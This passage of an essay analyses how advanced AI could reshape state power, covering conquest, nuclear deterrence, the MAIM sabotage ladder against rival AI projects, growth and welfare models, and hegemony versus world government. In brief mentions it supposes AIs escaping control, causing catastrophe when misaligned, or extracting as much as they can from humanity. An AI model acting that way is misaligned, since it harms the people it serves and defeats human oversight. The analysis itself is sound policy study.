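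Russia's losses doubled in a year, according to Saillofest (2026) in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*. From January 2025 to November 2026, Russia tended to gain less in months when its losses were heavier. Ukraine put Russian losses in October at over 54,000 troops (Cole 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*), though a government at war has reason to overstate its enemy's casualties.

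Russia has so far failed to conquer Ukraine but has kept a fifth of it. RealClearWorld warns that if Russia keeps this land, other powers may be tempted to seize territory too, particularly if other governments recognise the transfer. Goettlich points out that the American president has also threatened to take over Canada, Gaza, Greenland and the Panama Canal.

### Defeating a defended country

AI could bring back the conquest of whole states only if it let an attacker win with losses it could accept. The war in Ukraine is evidence that current drones don't do this when both sides have them, because small, cheap weapons that can find a moving vehicle make it dangerous to advance.

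The argument that AI could bring back conquest assumes a much more lopsided contest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a country with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. In the paper's scenario, superintelligence comes from AI that does AI research. Even if ten thousand copies of a world-class artificial researcher, each working perhaps a hundred times as fast as a person, sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The resulting AI could then design weapons, such as advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, faster than rivals could respond.

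The Aztec comparison is weaker than it looks, because Cortés had thousands of local allies, chiefly from Tlaxcala. Sharman found that Europeans overseas generally depended on such help. Even if an AI could design a drone in an afternoon, building enough of them for an army would take longer, because it requires factories, machine tools, metals and explosives. But an attacker can copy software at once, so a one-sided advantage would probably appear first in cyberattacks.

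A cyberattack can shut down a power station, but someone still has to occupy the country to conquer it. Cyberattacks are better suited to coercion. A government that could black out a neighbour whenever it liked might get what it wanted without sending troops.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence in place and a "strategic monopoly" that removes it. To have a monopoly, a state would need to be able to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or shoot down those it did fire. AI might help with the first by locating submarines in a "transparent ocean" or tracking mobile launchers, and with the second by guiding better missile defences.

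Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If missile defences also stop nine in ten of the missiles fired, each launcher has a one in a thousand chance of getting a missile through, and the probability that none does is about 90 percent. Even with this extraordinary military performance, the attacker runs roughly a one in ten risk of losing a city.

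The chances would not really be independent, because an AI that has misunderstood how the rival hides its launchers may miss thirty of them for the same reason. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack to check for such a mistake. The rival would also respond by building more launchers and decoys and using AI to hide them. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI deception, a "fog of war machine", among possible superweapons, but deception would help a country hiding its missiles at least as much as one hunting them.

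Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence soon, because of practical obstacles like these. The counterargument in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, including weapons nobody has thought of. This is a good reason not to treat today's obstacles as permanent. But an attacker would need to be nearly certain that a strike was safe, and the argument doesn't establish when it would be.

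A partial improvement could still be dangerous. A government that fears losing its launchers may prepare to fire them on the first warning of an attack, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm. The obstacles protect only nuclear powers and the allies they would fight for. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor such an ally would have to rely on its own defences and on other governments' dislike of conquest.

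### Holding a country without its people

A common rule of thumb is that an occupation needs 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 600,000 for a country of 30 million. Germany avoided much of this burden in occupied France because French officials kept the country running. But workers could slow down and officials could lose files, which gave the French a little influence over how much Germany took.

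AI might remove an occupier's need for collaborators, just as it might remove a government's need for its own citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable. The inhabitants of a conquered country would then have even less protection than the French had, since the occupier would lose nothing by removing them.

It is less clear whether such a conquest would be profitable. In Coe and Markowitz's terms, AI has opposing effects on the cost of conquest. Suppose an invasion uses machines that could otherwise earn $50 billion a year. If AI makes each machine twice as productive at home and halves the number the invasion needs, the invasion still costs $50 billion a year in lost earnings. Conquest becomes cheaper only if AI improves the machines' fighting more than it improves their other uses.

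AI also changes what is worth taking. If machines can do skilled work anywhere, a conqueror gains little from capturing engineers and more from capturing minerals, energy and sites for data centres. Many of these are in thinly populated places, which governments already prefer to seize. Taiwan's chip factories are the main exception. They are probably the most valuable industrial target in the world, but they depend on foreign machines, materials and software, and the defenders could destroy them before an invader took control. Overall, AI seems more likely to encourage seizures of resource-rich land than the conquest of large, populated countries.

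### Outgrowing everybody else

A country might not need to attack anyone if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to turn capital into labour, so that a country's power would depend more on the quality of its AI and the number of chips it has to run it, and less on its population.

A country that produces 30 percent of the world's output would need about 46 years to reach 90 percent if it grew at 10 percent a year and the rest of the world at 3 percent. If it grew at 30 percent a year, it would need about 13. No country has sustained growth that fast, but past growth may be a poor guide to an economy in which machines build and run more machines.

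Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that one country might outgrow the rest of the world because AI could make an economy's growth rate rise as it gets larger. With ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the growth rate rises with size, the larger country pulls further ahead each year, even when both have the same technology.

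History gives some reason to doubt that a leading state would keep its advantage. The United States produced about half of the world's industrial output in 1945, but its share fell as other countries rebuilt and copied its methods. Rivals would have 13 years to buy, copy or steal the leader's AI, and the leader would probably need to import some of its metals and equipment from them. But copying takes time, and if the leader made ten years of progress at the old pace every year, a rival two years behind would be behind by twenty years of progress at that pace.

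Being richer also doesn't disarm a country's rivals by itself. North Korea's economy is a tiny fraction of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. A country with 90 percent of world output could afford defences that no country can build today, and could buy the loyalty of its neighbours' politicians and companies. Small states might then keep their borders but make few important decisions. In the Price equation, an economy that outgrows the rest would count as the growth of a winner, even if no state died.

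### How a shift in power can start a war

Both sides lose something in a war, so there should be some peaceful deal that each prefers to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon used this observation in 1995 to ask why rational governments fight anyway. One answer is that each side has secrets about its strength and a reason to bluff. AI could make this worse, since a government can't demonstrate a secret cyberweapon without helping its rival defend against it. Another answer is that governments can't always commit to keeping a deal.

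Suppose two countries, A and B, both claim the income from a shipping route, which will be 100 a year for the next ten years. A war would give all the remaining income to the winner and would cost each side 100. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 from fighting. Splitting the income evenly would give each 500, so they have no reason to fight.

Now suppose both countries know that AI will raise A's chance of winning to 90 percent next year. A could then expect 0.9 × 900 − 100 = 710 from a war over the remaining nine years, so it will accept no less in a deal. That leaves B at most 190 of the 900. Even if A gives B the whole 100 this year, B gets only 290 from peace, while it expects 400 from attacking now. B therefore attacks, even though neither country wants the other's territory.

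A would gladly promise to keep splitting the income evenly. But B can work out that next year keeping the promise would be worth 450 to A and breaking it would be worth 710. A's present leaders may be sincere, but that doesn't help B much if a different government takes over.

The speed of the change matters more than its size. In this example, B attacks only if A's chance of winning will jump above about 78 percent within the year. If that chance rises gradually to 90 percent, at 5 points a year, A can compensate B for each step, and peace remains possible.

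Governments have faced shifts like this before. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the atomic bomb, and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the United States coexisted with both countries after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and China did in 1964. This history is only partly reassuring about superintelligence, because a rival's first bomb threatened American cities but not American independence.

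### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would respond to a bid for superintelligence with sabotage, which takes far fewer resources than war. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Rivals have reason to intervene because the project's owner may dominate everyone else by succeeding or endanger everyone by losing control of the AI.

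They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly damage the training process, much as the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

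A government that expects this treatment should not start the project. Burying a data centre would offer only limited protection, since construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere before it was finished. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to say in advance how it would respond to specific actions. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They intend the standoff to allow time for such arrangements and do not expect it to last for decades.

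In the example of A and B, sabotage could prevent the war. If B could easily use it to keep A's chance of winning next year below 78 percent, B would no longer need to attack now.

The most serious difficulty is knowing when to act. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but AI improves gradually, and an important advance may be a few lines of code on a computer that was already running. Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A government risks acting too late if it waits for proof and wrecking a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. The leading companies also use the same data centres for research and for ordinary customers, so the two uses are hard to tell apart from outside.

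Sabotage also causes more delay than lasting damage, because the victim can restore a backup, move to another site and improve its security. Mutual assured destruction deters countries because neither side would recover from a nuclear war. A country that expects sabotage to set it back only a few months might well take the risk, and would have a strong motive to hide its next attempt. If AI gets better at finding and fixing the flaws that hackers use, the leading country may become the hardest to sabotage.

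Bombing a data centre in the United States or China could also lead to escalation, because it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, whose government might not believe that the attack would stop there. Threatening such a strike is credible only if letting the rival's AI project continue looks worse. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that it does, but leaders who doubt that superintelligence is close won't agree.

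The proposal seems most likely to work while the most advanced AI requires a few enormous, visible data centres and both sides can damage them without bombs. Better algorithms would make it less effective by letting a smaller or more scattered project do the same work. It also mainly protects countries that can carry out the sabotage. Denmark or Costa Rica could not stop a superpower's AI project, so their safety would still depend on what the superpowers wanted from them and from each other.

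## Whether states with obedient AI must put power before welfare

Suppose two rival governments have AI that does exactly what they ask. One spends 30 percent of national output on surplus welfare, and the other spends 10 percent. Citizens of the first country live better, while the second country has more left over for data centres, factories and weapons. The AI's obedience to each government doesn't determine which of these spending choices military competition will reward.

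Obedient AI helps a generous government in one way, because its AI can plan, bargain and fight as skilfully as its rival's. Generosity then costs the state only the money it spends on welfare. But if the government asks its AI how to avoid falling behind, the honest answer may be to cut pensions. The argument's fifth premise is that AI leaves military competition in place but removes the reasons welfare was useful to power. Even if that is right, the pressure to cut welfare could be anything from trivial to overwhelming.

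### What the pressure depends on

The pressure on a government to give up surplus welfare is roughly a product of three things:

pressure = how often weak states are eliminated or subordinated × how far extra resources decide the outcome × how much power surplus welfare costs

If any of the three factors is close to zero, so is the pressure to put power before welfare. Suppose a state has a one in five chance per generation of facing a contest whose loser is conquered or subordinated, and that surplus welfare leaves it with 10 percent fewer resources than an otherwise equal rival. If resources matter a great deal, this shortfall might lower its chance of winning from 50 to 42 percent. Surplus welfare then adds 1.6 percentage points (a fifth of 8) to its risk of defeat per generation, an increase many governments would accept. If instead the contest is certain and surplus welfare halves the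 state's resources, the added risk is about 39 percentage points.

The risk of state death, the effect of power on survival, and the power gained by cutting welfare have each been small at some time in the past. Between 1816 and 1945 states died often, but their strength had little to do with whether they survived. Few states have died since 1945, and cutting welfare in a peacetime build-up adds very little power. Advanced AI could make all three larger at once.

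### How fast growth magnifies a difference

Spending on welfare could slow a country's growth much more than it does now if AI lets the country turn savings directly into growth. Restrepo (2025) argues that in an economy where AI can do all valuable work, growth comes from adding computing power. A country could then keep growing by reinvesting its output, without waiting for more workers.

Suppose two states start out equal and each grows at a rate of r(1 − w), where w is the share of output it spends on surplus welfare and r is how fast it would grow if it reinvested everything. The state that spends less on surplus welfare becomes twice as large as the other after ln 2 / (r × the gap in w) years.

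| Surplus welfare in the two states | r | Years until the leaner state is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 5% | 69 |
| 30% and 10% | 50% | 7 |
| 11% and 10% | 5% | 1,386 |
| 11% and 10% | 50% | 139 |

The generous state has decades to notice that it is falling behind and change course if r is 5 percent, but less than eight years if r is 50 percent. In the second case, the two economies would be growing at 35 and 45 percent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year for the world economy. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) acknowledges.

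What a lead is worth depends on the contest. With equal armies, and total resources A and B in place of revenue, Gennaioli and Voth's formula for the first state's chance of victory becomes

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

where m measures how far resources decide the outcome. A 2 to 1 lead again means a two in three chance if m is 1 and eight in nine if m is 3. With a welfare gap of only 1 point, seven years of growth at an r of 50 percent would give the leaner state a lead of less than 4 percent. Its chance of victory would be about 53 percent even if m is 3.

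The model assumes that a state reinvests whatever it doesn't spend on surplus welfare, but a ruler who cuts pensions may spend the savings on palaces instead. It also leaves out alliances and the possibility that one state copies the other. Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. The leading country has to invent new technology, while a country behind it can take apart one of its robots or train an AI on the outputs of its AI. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make.

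Trade also narrows the gap. If a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States today, cut itself off while the others kept trading with one another, it could not outgrow them, because together they would be the larger economy.

The model may also understate the danger of small differences, because growth could speed up as an economy gets larger. Suppose each state starts with a growth rate of 5% × (1 − w), which then rises in proportion to the size of its economy. A welfare gap of 1 point makes the leaner state twice as large after 22 years instead of 1,386. But the generous state reaches any given size at most three months after the leaner state does, so the gap is dangerous only if the leaner state can do something irreversible in those three months.

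### Welfare at a shrinking share of output

As a state gets richer, it can stay generous while spending a smaller share of its output on welfare. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that sufficiently strong AI would not leave people in material want, because governments could use the wealth it creates to pay everyone a basic income. Even if only the United States captured that wealth and its government gave nothing to other countries, rich Americans who care about the rest of the world might be able to end material poverty.

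The growth model gives this argument a good deal of support. Suppose both states start with an output of 100, and the generous one spends a fixed 30 a year on surplus welfare while its rival spends a fixed 10. After t years their outputs are

generous state: 30 + 70e^(rt)

leaner state: 10 + 90e^(rt)

The leaner state's lead now never exceeds 90 to 70, or about 29 percent, however fast both economies grow. With that lead, its chance of victory is 56 percent if m is 1 and 68 percent if m is 3. After seven years at an r of 50 percent, the generous state's output is about 23 times what it was, and surplus welfare takes 1.3 percent of it. The government could double every benefit and spend less than 3 percent of output.

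The leaner state gains most of its lead in the first few years, while welfare is still expensive relative to output. A generous government therefore faces the greatest danger early on, and it may be tempted to postpone welfare until it is safe. It would lose little in the long run by waiting, but people who are old or ill in the meantime would go without. A promise to provide welfare later is also hard to enforce, because by the time the government can afford to keep it, the government may no longer need anything from the people it made the promise to.

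Measuring the cost of welfare in money can also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies and machines might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even while the economy grows. A family's house and the fields that feed it take up the same amount of land however rich the country becomes. If data centres and solar farms could use that land far more profitably, letting people keep it would still be a real sacrifice.

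Citizens on a fixed income would also fall far behind as the economy grew. Their benefits would keep their value, but most of the new wealth would go to machines, armed forces and whoever owned them. This is much better than destitution, but voters with any real influence would probably want more.

### How much power is enough

A state doesn't need to be as strong as its rival if it can inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz calls nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". He thought a few bombs would be enough if they could survive an attack, and that they could because they are easy to hide and move. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his view that "not much is required to deter" and that even weak and poor states can build such a force.

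If Waltz is right, extra resources stop mattering once a state has a secure deterrent. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, as Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In a pure contest of resources, that would give the United States a 94 percent chance of victory even with an m of 1. Yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia would risk nuclear war over. Winter-Levy says the outcome of such disputes depends more on which side will accept a greater risk of escalation.

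A secure deterrent protects a state's territory and its government's survival better than it protects lesser interests. A nuclear power might still have to accept poor terms of trade from a much richer rival, since a threat to start a nuclear war over tariffs isn't believable. But a state that only has to avoid conquest could spend a great deal on its citizens.

How much a state must spend on arms also depends on what its rival builds. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a state that spends $1 billion on missiles forces its rival to spend $10 billion on defence. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 for the rival alone, the rival can stop the same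 missiles for $100 million. The state that is behind in AI then has to keep enlarging its arsenal, and it spends more on each addition than the rival spends to counter it.

Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of the work is intellectual. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales took 21 to 22 percent. Even if AI did all of that work for free, between a third and a half of the cost would remain, so a tenfold fall would also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects some of this, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 although its materials may cost only a few thousand.

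The argument also requires one side to have much better AI than the other. If both have equally good AI, missiles and interceptors both become cheaper, and the ratio of their costs need not change. Deterrence is therefore a good reply for two evenly matched nuclear powers but a weaker one for a nuclear power that has fallen far behind.

A government may arm more than it needs to because it can't be sure how much is enough. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, warns that fear of being left behind may push states to put more AI and automation into their nuclear forces. The same fear could lead a government to cut pensions to pay for a stronger deterrent, even if the existing one would have been enough.

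### Rivalry as a reason to automate

Military competition could also harm citizens even if governments don't cut welfare to pay for weapons. Kulveit and colleagues say geopolitical competition is one of the main reasons for governments to hand their functions to AI. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives AI more power. They expect early adopters to gain most in military technology, economic planning and diplomacy.

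The growth model suggests that the pressure to automate would be much stronger than the pressure to cut welfare. Suppose two states start at the same size. One refuses to automate, so its r stays at 5 percent, and it spends 10 percent of its output on surplus welfare. The other automates, has an r of 50 percent and spends 30 percent on surplus welfare. The automated state becomes twice as large as its rival in a little over two years. A state with AI could therefore spend generously on welfare and still easily outgrow a state that refused AI. But once it had automated, it would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to be generous.

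Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent people from losing influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to their paper, doubts that the pressure to "compete viciously" is strong enough to strip everyone of power. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an understanding. Truthful AI can also warn leaders that they are heading for disaster. The reply's rough guess is that all people losing power, even though AI does what its owners want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

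Repeated dealings limit what a state can gain by cutting welfare before its rival does. Suppose both states spend 30 percent on surplus welfare. Then one secretly cuts its share to 10 percent, and the other notices a year later and does the same. At an r of 5 percent, the first state gains a permanent lead of 1 percent. At 50 percent, its lead is about 10.5 percent, which raises its chance of victory to 57 percent if m is 3. Faster growth makes secrecy more valuable, but a government that watches its rival's budget closely can stay generous for as long as the rival does. Its citizens would be less secure, since they could lose their benefits if the rival cut its own.

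Truthful advice may help less than assumed in the reply. One commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues worries that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences will not supply wisdom they lack. A president who dislikes hearing about long-term risks could tell an obedient AI to stop mentioning them.

The reply also accepts that ordinary citizens might lose their influence while politicians, executives and owners of capital keep theirs. Cooperation among leaders might not prevent this, because two governments could agree to stop an arms race and spend the savings on themselves.

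### Neglect without a rival

Rulers can neglect their citizens even when no foreign state threatens them. Qin kept conscripting labourers for walls and palaces after it had conquered its last rival, and an arms race doesn't explain the high infant mortality in oil-rich Equatorial Guinea. Kulveit and colleagues describe a motive for automation that doesn't depend on foreign competition. AI officials that a ruler can control don't build up their own power bases, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience.

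For this reason, *The Intelligence Curse* proposes remedies that are partly domestic. It recommends putting AI in the hands of ordinary people and making institutions more democratic. It also recommends protecting the world against AI catastrophes, partly because security threats lead people to call for more centralised power. A government could likewise use a foreign rival as an excuse for cuts it wanted to make anyway.

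Rivalry can even protect people who are able to leave. Thompson (2025) models superintelligent AIs that want to take as much as they can from humanity. When people can flee from one AI to another, competition limits how much each AI takes. An AI with no rivals is restrained only by its interest in people's future output. Something similar happened among the Warring States, whose courts competed to hire thinkers.

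But these restraints work only while people produce something a ruler wants. If machines do all the useful work, a rival state has no selfish reason to admit refugees.

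## Ways to end selection among states: hegemony, security communities and world government

A government can safely spend on its citizens and grow more slowly than its rivals if none of them can conquer it or dictate its policies. Nuclear weapons give a few states that security. Three other arrangements could give it to the rest. A hegemon, a state much stronger than the others, makes attacks unprofitable by punishing whoever starts one. The members of a security community no longer expect or prepare for war with one another. A world government takes control of armies away from separate states. Binding arms agreements do less because they remove particular weapons but not the rivalry.

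| Arrangement | What it removes | Who commands the armies | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemony | The profit from attacking | Each state, with one far stronger than the rest | The American-led order after 1945 |
| Security community | The expectation of war between members | Each state | The Nordic countries |
| World government | States' power to go to war on their own | A common authority | None worldwide, but China after Qin's conquest in one region |
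| Arms agreement | Some weapons | Each state | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

### A hegemon that punishes attackers

In the autumn of 1956 Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States withheld financial help that Britain needed to defend the pound, and British and French troops had left Egypt by Christmas. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) cites Suez as a case of an American president putting hard pressure on allies. Suez is also good evidence that a hegemon can stop an invasion, because the United States acted against its friends.

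A would-be attacker weighs the gain from an attack against the likely punishment. If a province is worth 10 and punishment would mean a loss of 30, attacking isn't worthwhile as long as the chance of punishment is above one in three. A fall in that chance from 90 to 40 percent doesn't change the decision, but a further fall to 30 percent does. A declining hegemon may therefore keep the peace for years and then lose control suddenly. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Britain was no longer willing to risk a war to stop it, and the United States had not yet taken over that role. The League of Nations imposed sanctions that left out oil, and Italy annexed Ethiopia the following year.

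Nobody can easily punish the hegemon itself. Walt calls the United States under Donald Trump a predatory hegemon, one that exploits its allies as readily as its rivals. Trump threatened tariffs on European states that opposed an American annexation of Greenland. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine.

Walt argues that the United States behaved more mildly during the Cold War because its leaders needed prosperous allies to contain the Soviet Union. A rival thus gave the hegemon a reason to treat its dependants well, much as rivals gave early modern kings a reason to bargain with taxpayers. But rivalry is evidently not enough to ensure good treatment, since the United States has become more predatory even though it now has a powerful rival in China.

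Walt expects this strategy to fail because other states can reduce their dependence on the United States by turning to other great powers. This assumes that those powers can offer an alternative. He also notes that weak states tolerate coercion when they depend heavily on the hegemon's market or protection. A country with a long lead in AI could make them similarly dependent, and might be able to exploit them for much longer.

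### States that stop expecting war

*Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), by the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues, made the idea of a security community well known. They examined how groups of people around the North Atlantic had stopped fighting one another, using cases such as the unification of Germany and the separation of Norway from Sweden. Their test was whether people had "dependable expectations of peaceful change", meaning that they could count on settling disputes without violence.

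Deutsch's group distinguished amalgamated security communities, which have a common government, from pluralistic ones, whose members stay independent. A common government did not prevent the American Civil War, which began in 1861 and killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The group found pluralistic communities easier to create and preserve. Their members needed only to hold compatible values, be able to respond to one another's needs without force, and behave in ways the others could predict.

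The Nordic countries, which have not fought one another since 1814, are the best example of a security community. When Norway's parliament dissolved the union with Sweden in 1905, both countries called up troops, but they negotiated a settlement under which Norway dismantled border forts and both sides accepted a neutral zone. In 1921 the League of Nations awarded the Åland Islands to Finland, although nearly all the islanders spoke Swedish and most wanted to join Sweden. Sweden protested but accepted the decision.

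France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years when the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed in 1950 to put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. This would make it hard for either country to build up an arms industry against the other, and Schuman hoped it would make war between them "materially impossible". The joint authority grew into the European Union. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan to merge the armies as well.

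Scholars dispute whether democracy, trade or American protection caused this peace. Their effects are hard to separate in western Europe, because all three began or resumed there within a few years of 1945. Trade alone is an unlikely explanation, since Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. American troops in West Germany probably mattered a lot, because they protected France from a German revival as well as from the Soviet Union.

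But the Nordic peace began long before NATO, so American protection was not necessary for it. Nor did that protection stop Greece and Turkey from coming close to war over Cyprus in 1974, although both belonged to the alliance. Full democracy was not necessary either, since Sweden did not give all men the vote until after the settlement of 1905. The habit of settling disputes peacefully may partly sustain itself once governments stop planning for war with each other.

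Countries can also lose that habit. Deutsch's North Atlantic area included both Denmark and the United States. In December 2025 Danish military intelligence warned, in a passage Walt quotes, that the United States "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies". By Deutsch's test, two countries stop being a security community once one of them has to take seriously the possibility that the other will use force against it. AI could strain other security communities by making governments harder for one another to predict, particularly if one of them might secretly gain a large advantage.

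A security community also doesn't end military competition with outsiders. Its members can stop arming against each other, but they still have to keep up militarily with any hostile state outside the community, as the Baltic states are doing now.

### Is a world state inevitable?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of republics that would renounce war but keep their sovereignty. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and feared that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

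Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that the world will move beyond a federation to a world state, applying Weber's definition of the state to the whole planet. This would require states everywhere to stop seeing each other as physical threats and to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. It would also require a common authority that can make binding decisions about the use of force. The world state would not need a president, and national armies could survive as its contractors.

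Part of the argument is about weapons. States that can't trust each other look for a technological lead, rivals copy whatever works, and war becomes more destructive. The other part is about what Wendt calls the struggle for recognition, the demand of people and groups that others respect their rights. These two pressures push the world through five stages:

1. States regard each other as enemies and may conquer one another.
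2. They accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars.
3. They give up war, though none has a duty to help a victim of attack.
4. They promise to defend one another, but each may withdraw.
5. A world state enforces the peace.

Each of the first four stages is unstable because people remain exposed to violence. Even in the fourth, a sovereign government keeps the right to change its mind and kill foreigners. The world may return to an earlier stage at any point, but Wendt expects it to move forward again. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge within a century. As evidence of the trend, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has fewer than 200 today.

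Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that people have a choice about almost everything except death, including whether to form a world state. Wendt also raises two problems for the argument from weapons. Nuclear deterrence may make a standoff tolerable enough that states prefer it to giving up their sovereignty. And even if every state would be safer under a common authority, none can safely disarm before the others do. Wendt thinks the struggle for recognition overcomes both problems, but this claim is much harder to test than one about weapons. The number of states also rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up.

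Wendt argues that if one state conquered the world and refused to treat the conquered as equals, they would eventually break away. With AI, a conqueror might be able to stop them through automated armies and thorough surveillance. A world state could then last without giving its people the recognition that was supposed to make it stable.

Shaw (2015) argues in *Global State Formation in the 21st Century* that something like a global state already exists in the American-led group of Western countries and the international institutions it dominates. Shaw calls this development highly contradictory, and the quarrel over Greenland supports that description. Wendt's stricter definition is more useful here, because countries that can still threaten each other with force have not escaped military competition.

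### Shared control and the singleton

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons have made the state obsolete as a protector. As Wendt summarises the argument, states used to resemble billiard balls and are now more like eggs, which a determined attack can easily break. But Deudney thinks a world ruler would be as dangerous as a world without rules. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he looks for a union in which armed members restrain each other and the central government. His model is the early United States, where the states kept their own militias and the federal army was small.

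This gives citizens some protection against their own government, because nobody commands all the weapons. It also leaves the members able to fight. In 1861 the Southern states had officers, weapons and militias of their own when they left the Union.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that unrestrained competition might eventually favour beings that spend nothing on what makes life worth living. A singleton could prevent this, for instance by taxing the most ruthless competitors and subsidising the rest. Bostrom extends the argument about competition and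 surplus welfare from states to all future intelligent life, and concludes that only coordination at the highest level can reliably stop the process.

### What would discipline a government with no rivals

Rulers often served taxpayers and soldiers because they needed their help against other rulers. A world government would have no foreign enemy, so it would lose that reason to serve them. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel makes the best-known case for keeping rivals. He argues that Europe's later prosperity depended on nobody rebuilding the Roman Empire. Competing rulers had to bargain with merchants and assemblies, and people with unwelcome ideas could move to another state. Columbus, for example, took his plan to Castile after Portugal turned him down.

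Scheidel accepts that Europe's political division also brought centuries of war. Europeans paid much higher taxes than the Chinese, whose government had no equal nearby. Chinese emperors still had to worry about rebellion, and the fall of Qin had shown how quickly one could spread. Unity was therefore not always worse for the people living under it, although Scheidel's argument is mainly about long-run growth and new ideas.

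Obedient AI could weaken both kinds of discipline on rulers, who would have less need to bargain with people and less reason to fear revolt. Scheidel's history is therefore a poor reason to preserve military rivalry among states that don't need their citizens, because the danger of war would remain without most of what made competition useful.

Separate states would still have the advantage that a disaster in one need not become permanent everywhere. Suppose a world government has a 5 percent chance of turning into a tyranny in each generation. If nobody can ever remove the tyranny, the world has about a 40 percent chance of falling under one within ten generations, and that chance keeps rising with time. Halving the risk per generation lowers the figure to 22 percent but only delays the outcome. If a tyranny instead has a 50 percent chance of ending in each generation, then at the original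 5 percent risk the world spends about 9 percent of its time under one in the long run.

Being able to replace a bad world government matters even more than making one unlikely. Elections would make replacement possible only if no single office controlled the armed forces. A constitution could require several elected bodies to approve any use of automated weapons, and let provinces keep their own forces, as Deudney's model suggests. Free movement between provinces would preserve a little of what Scheidel admires in Europe. But provincial forces strong enough to resist a tyrant could also start a civil war, a risk no constitution can remove completely.

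### Treaties that limit weapons

States can limit weapons without giving up their sovereignty. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from outside.

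Such treaties work while each side thinks it gains more by staying in than by leaving. The United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

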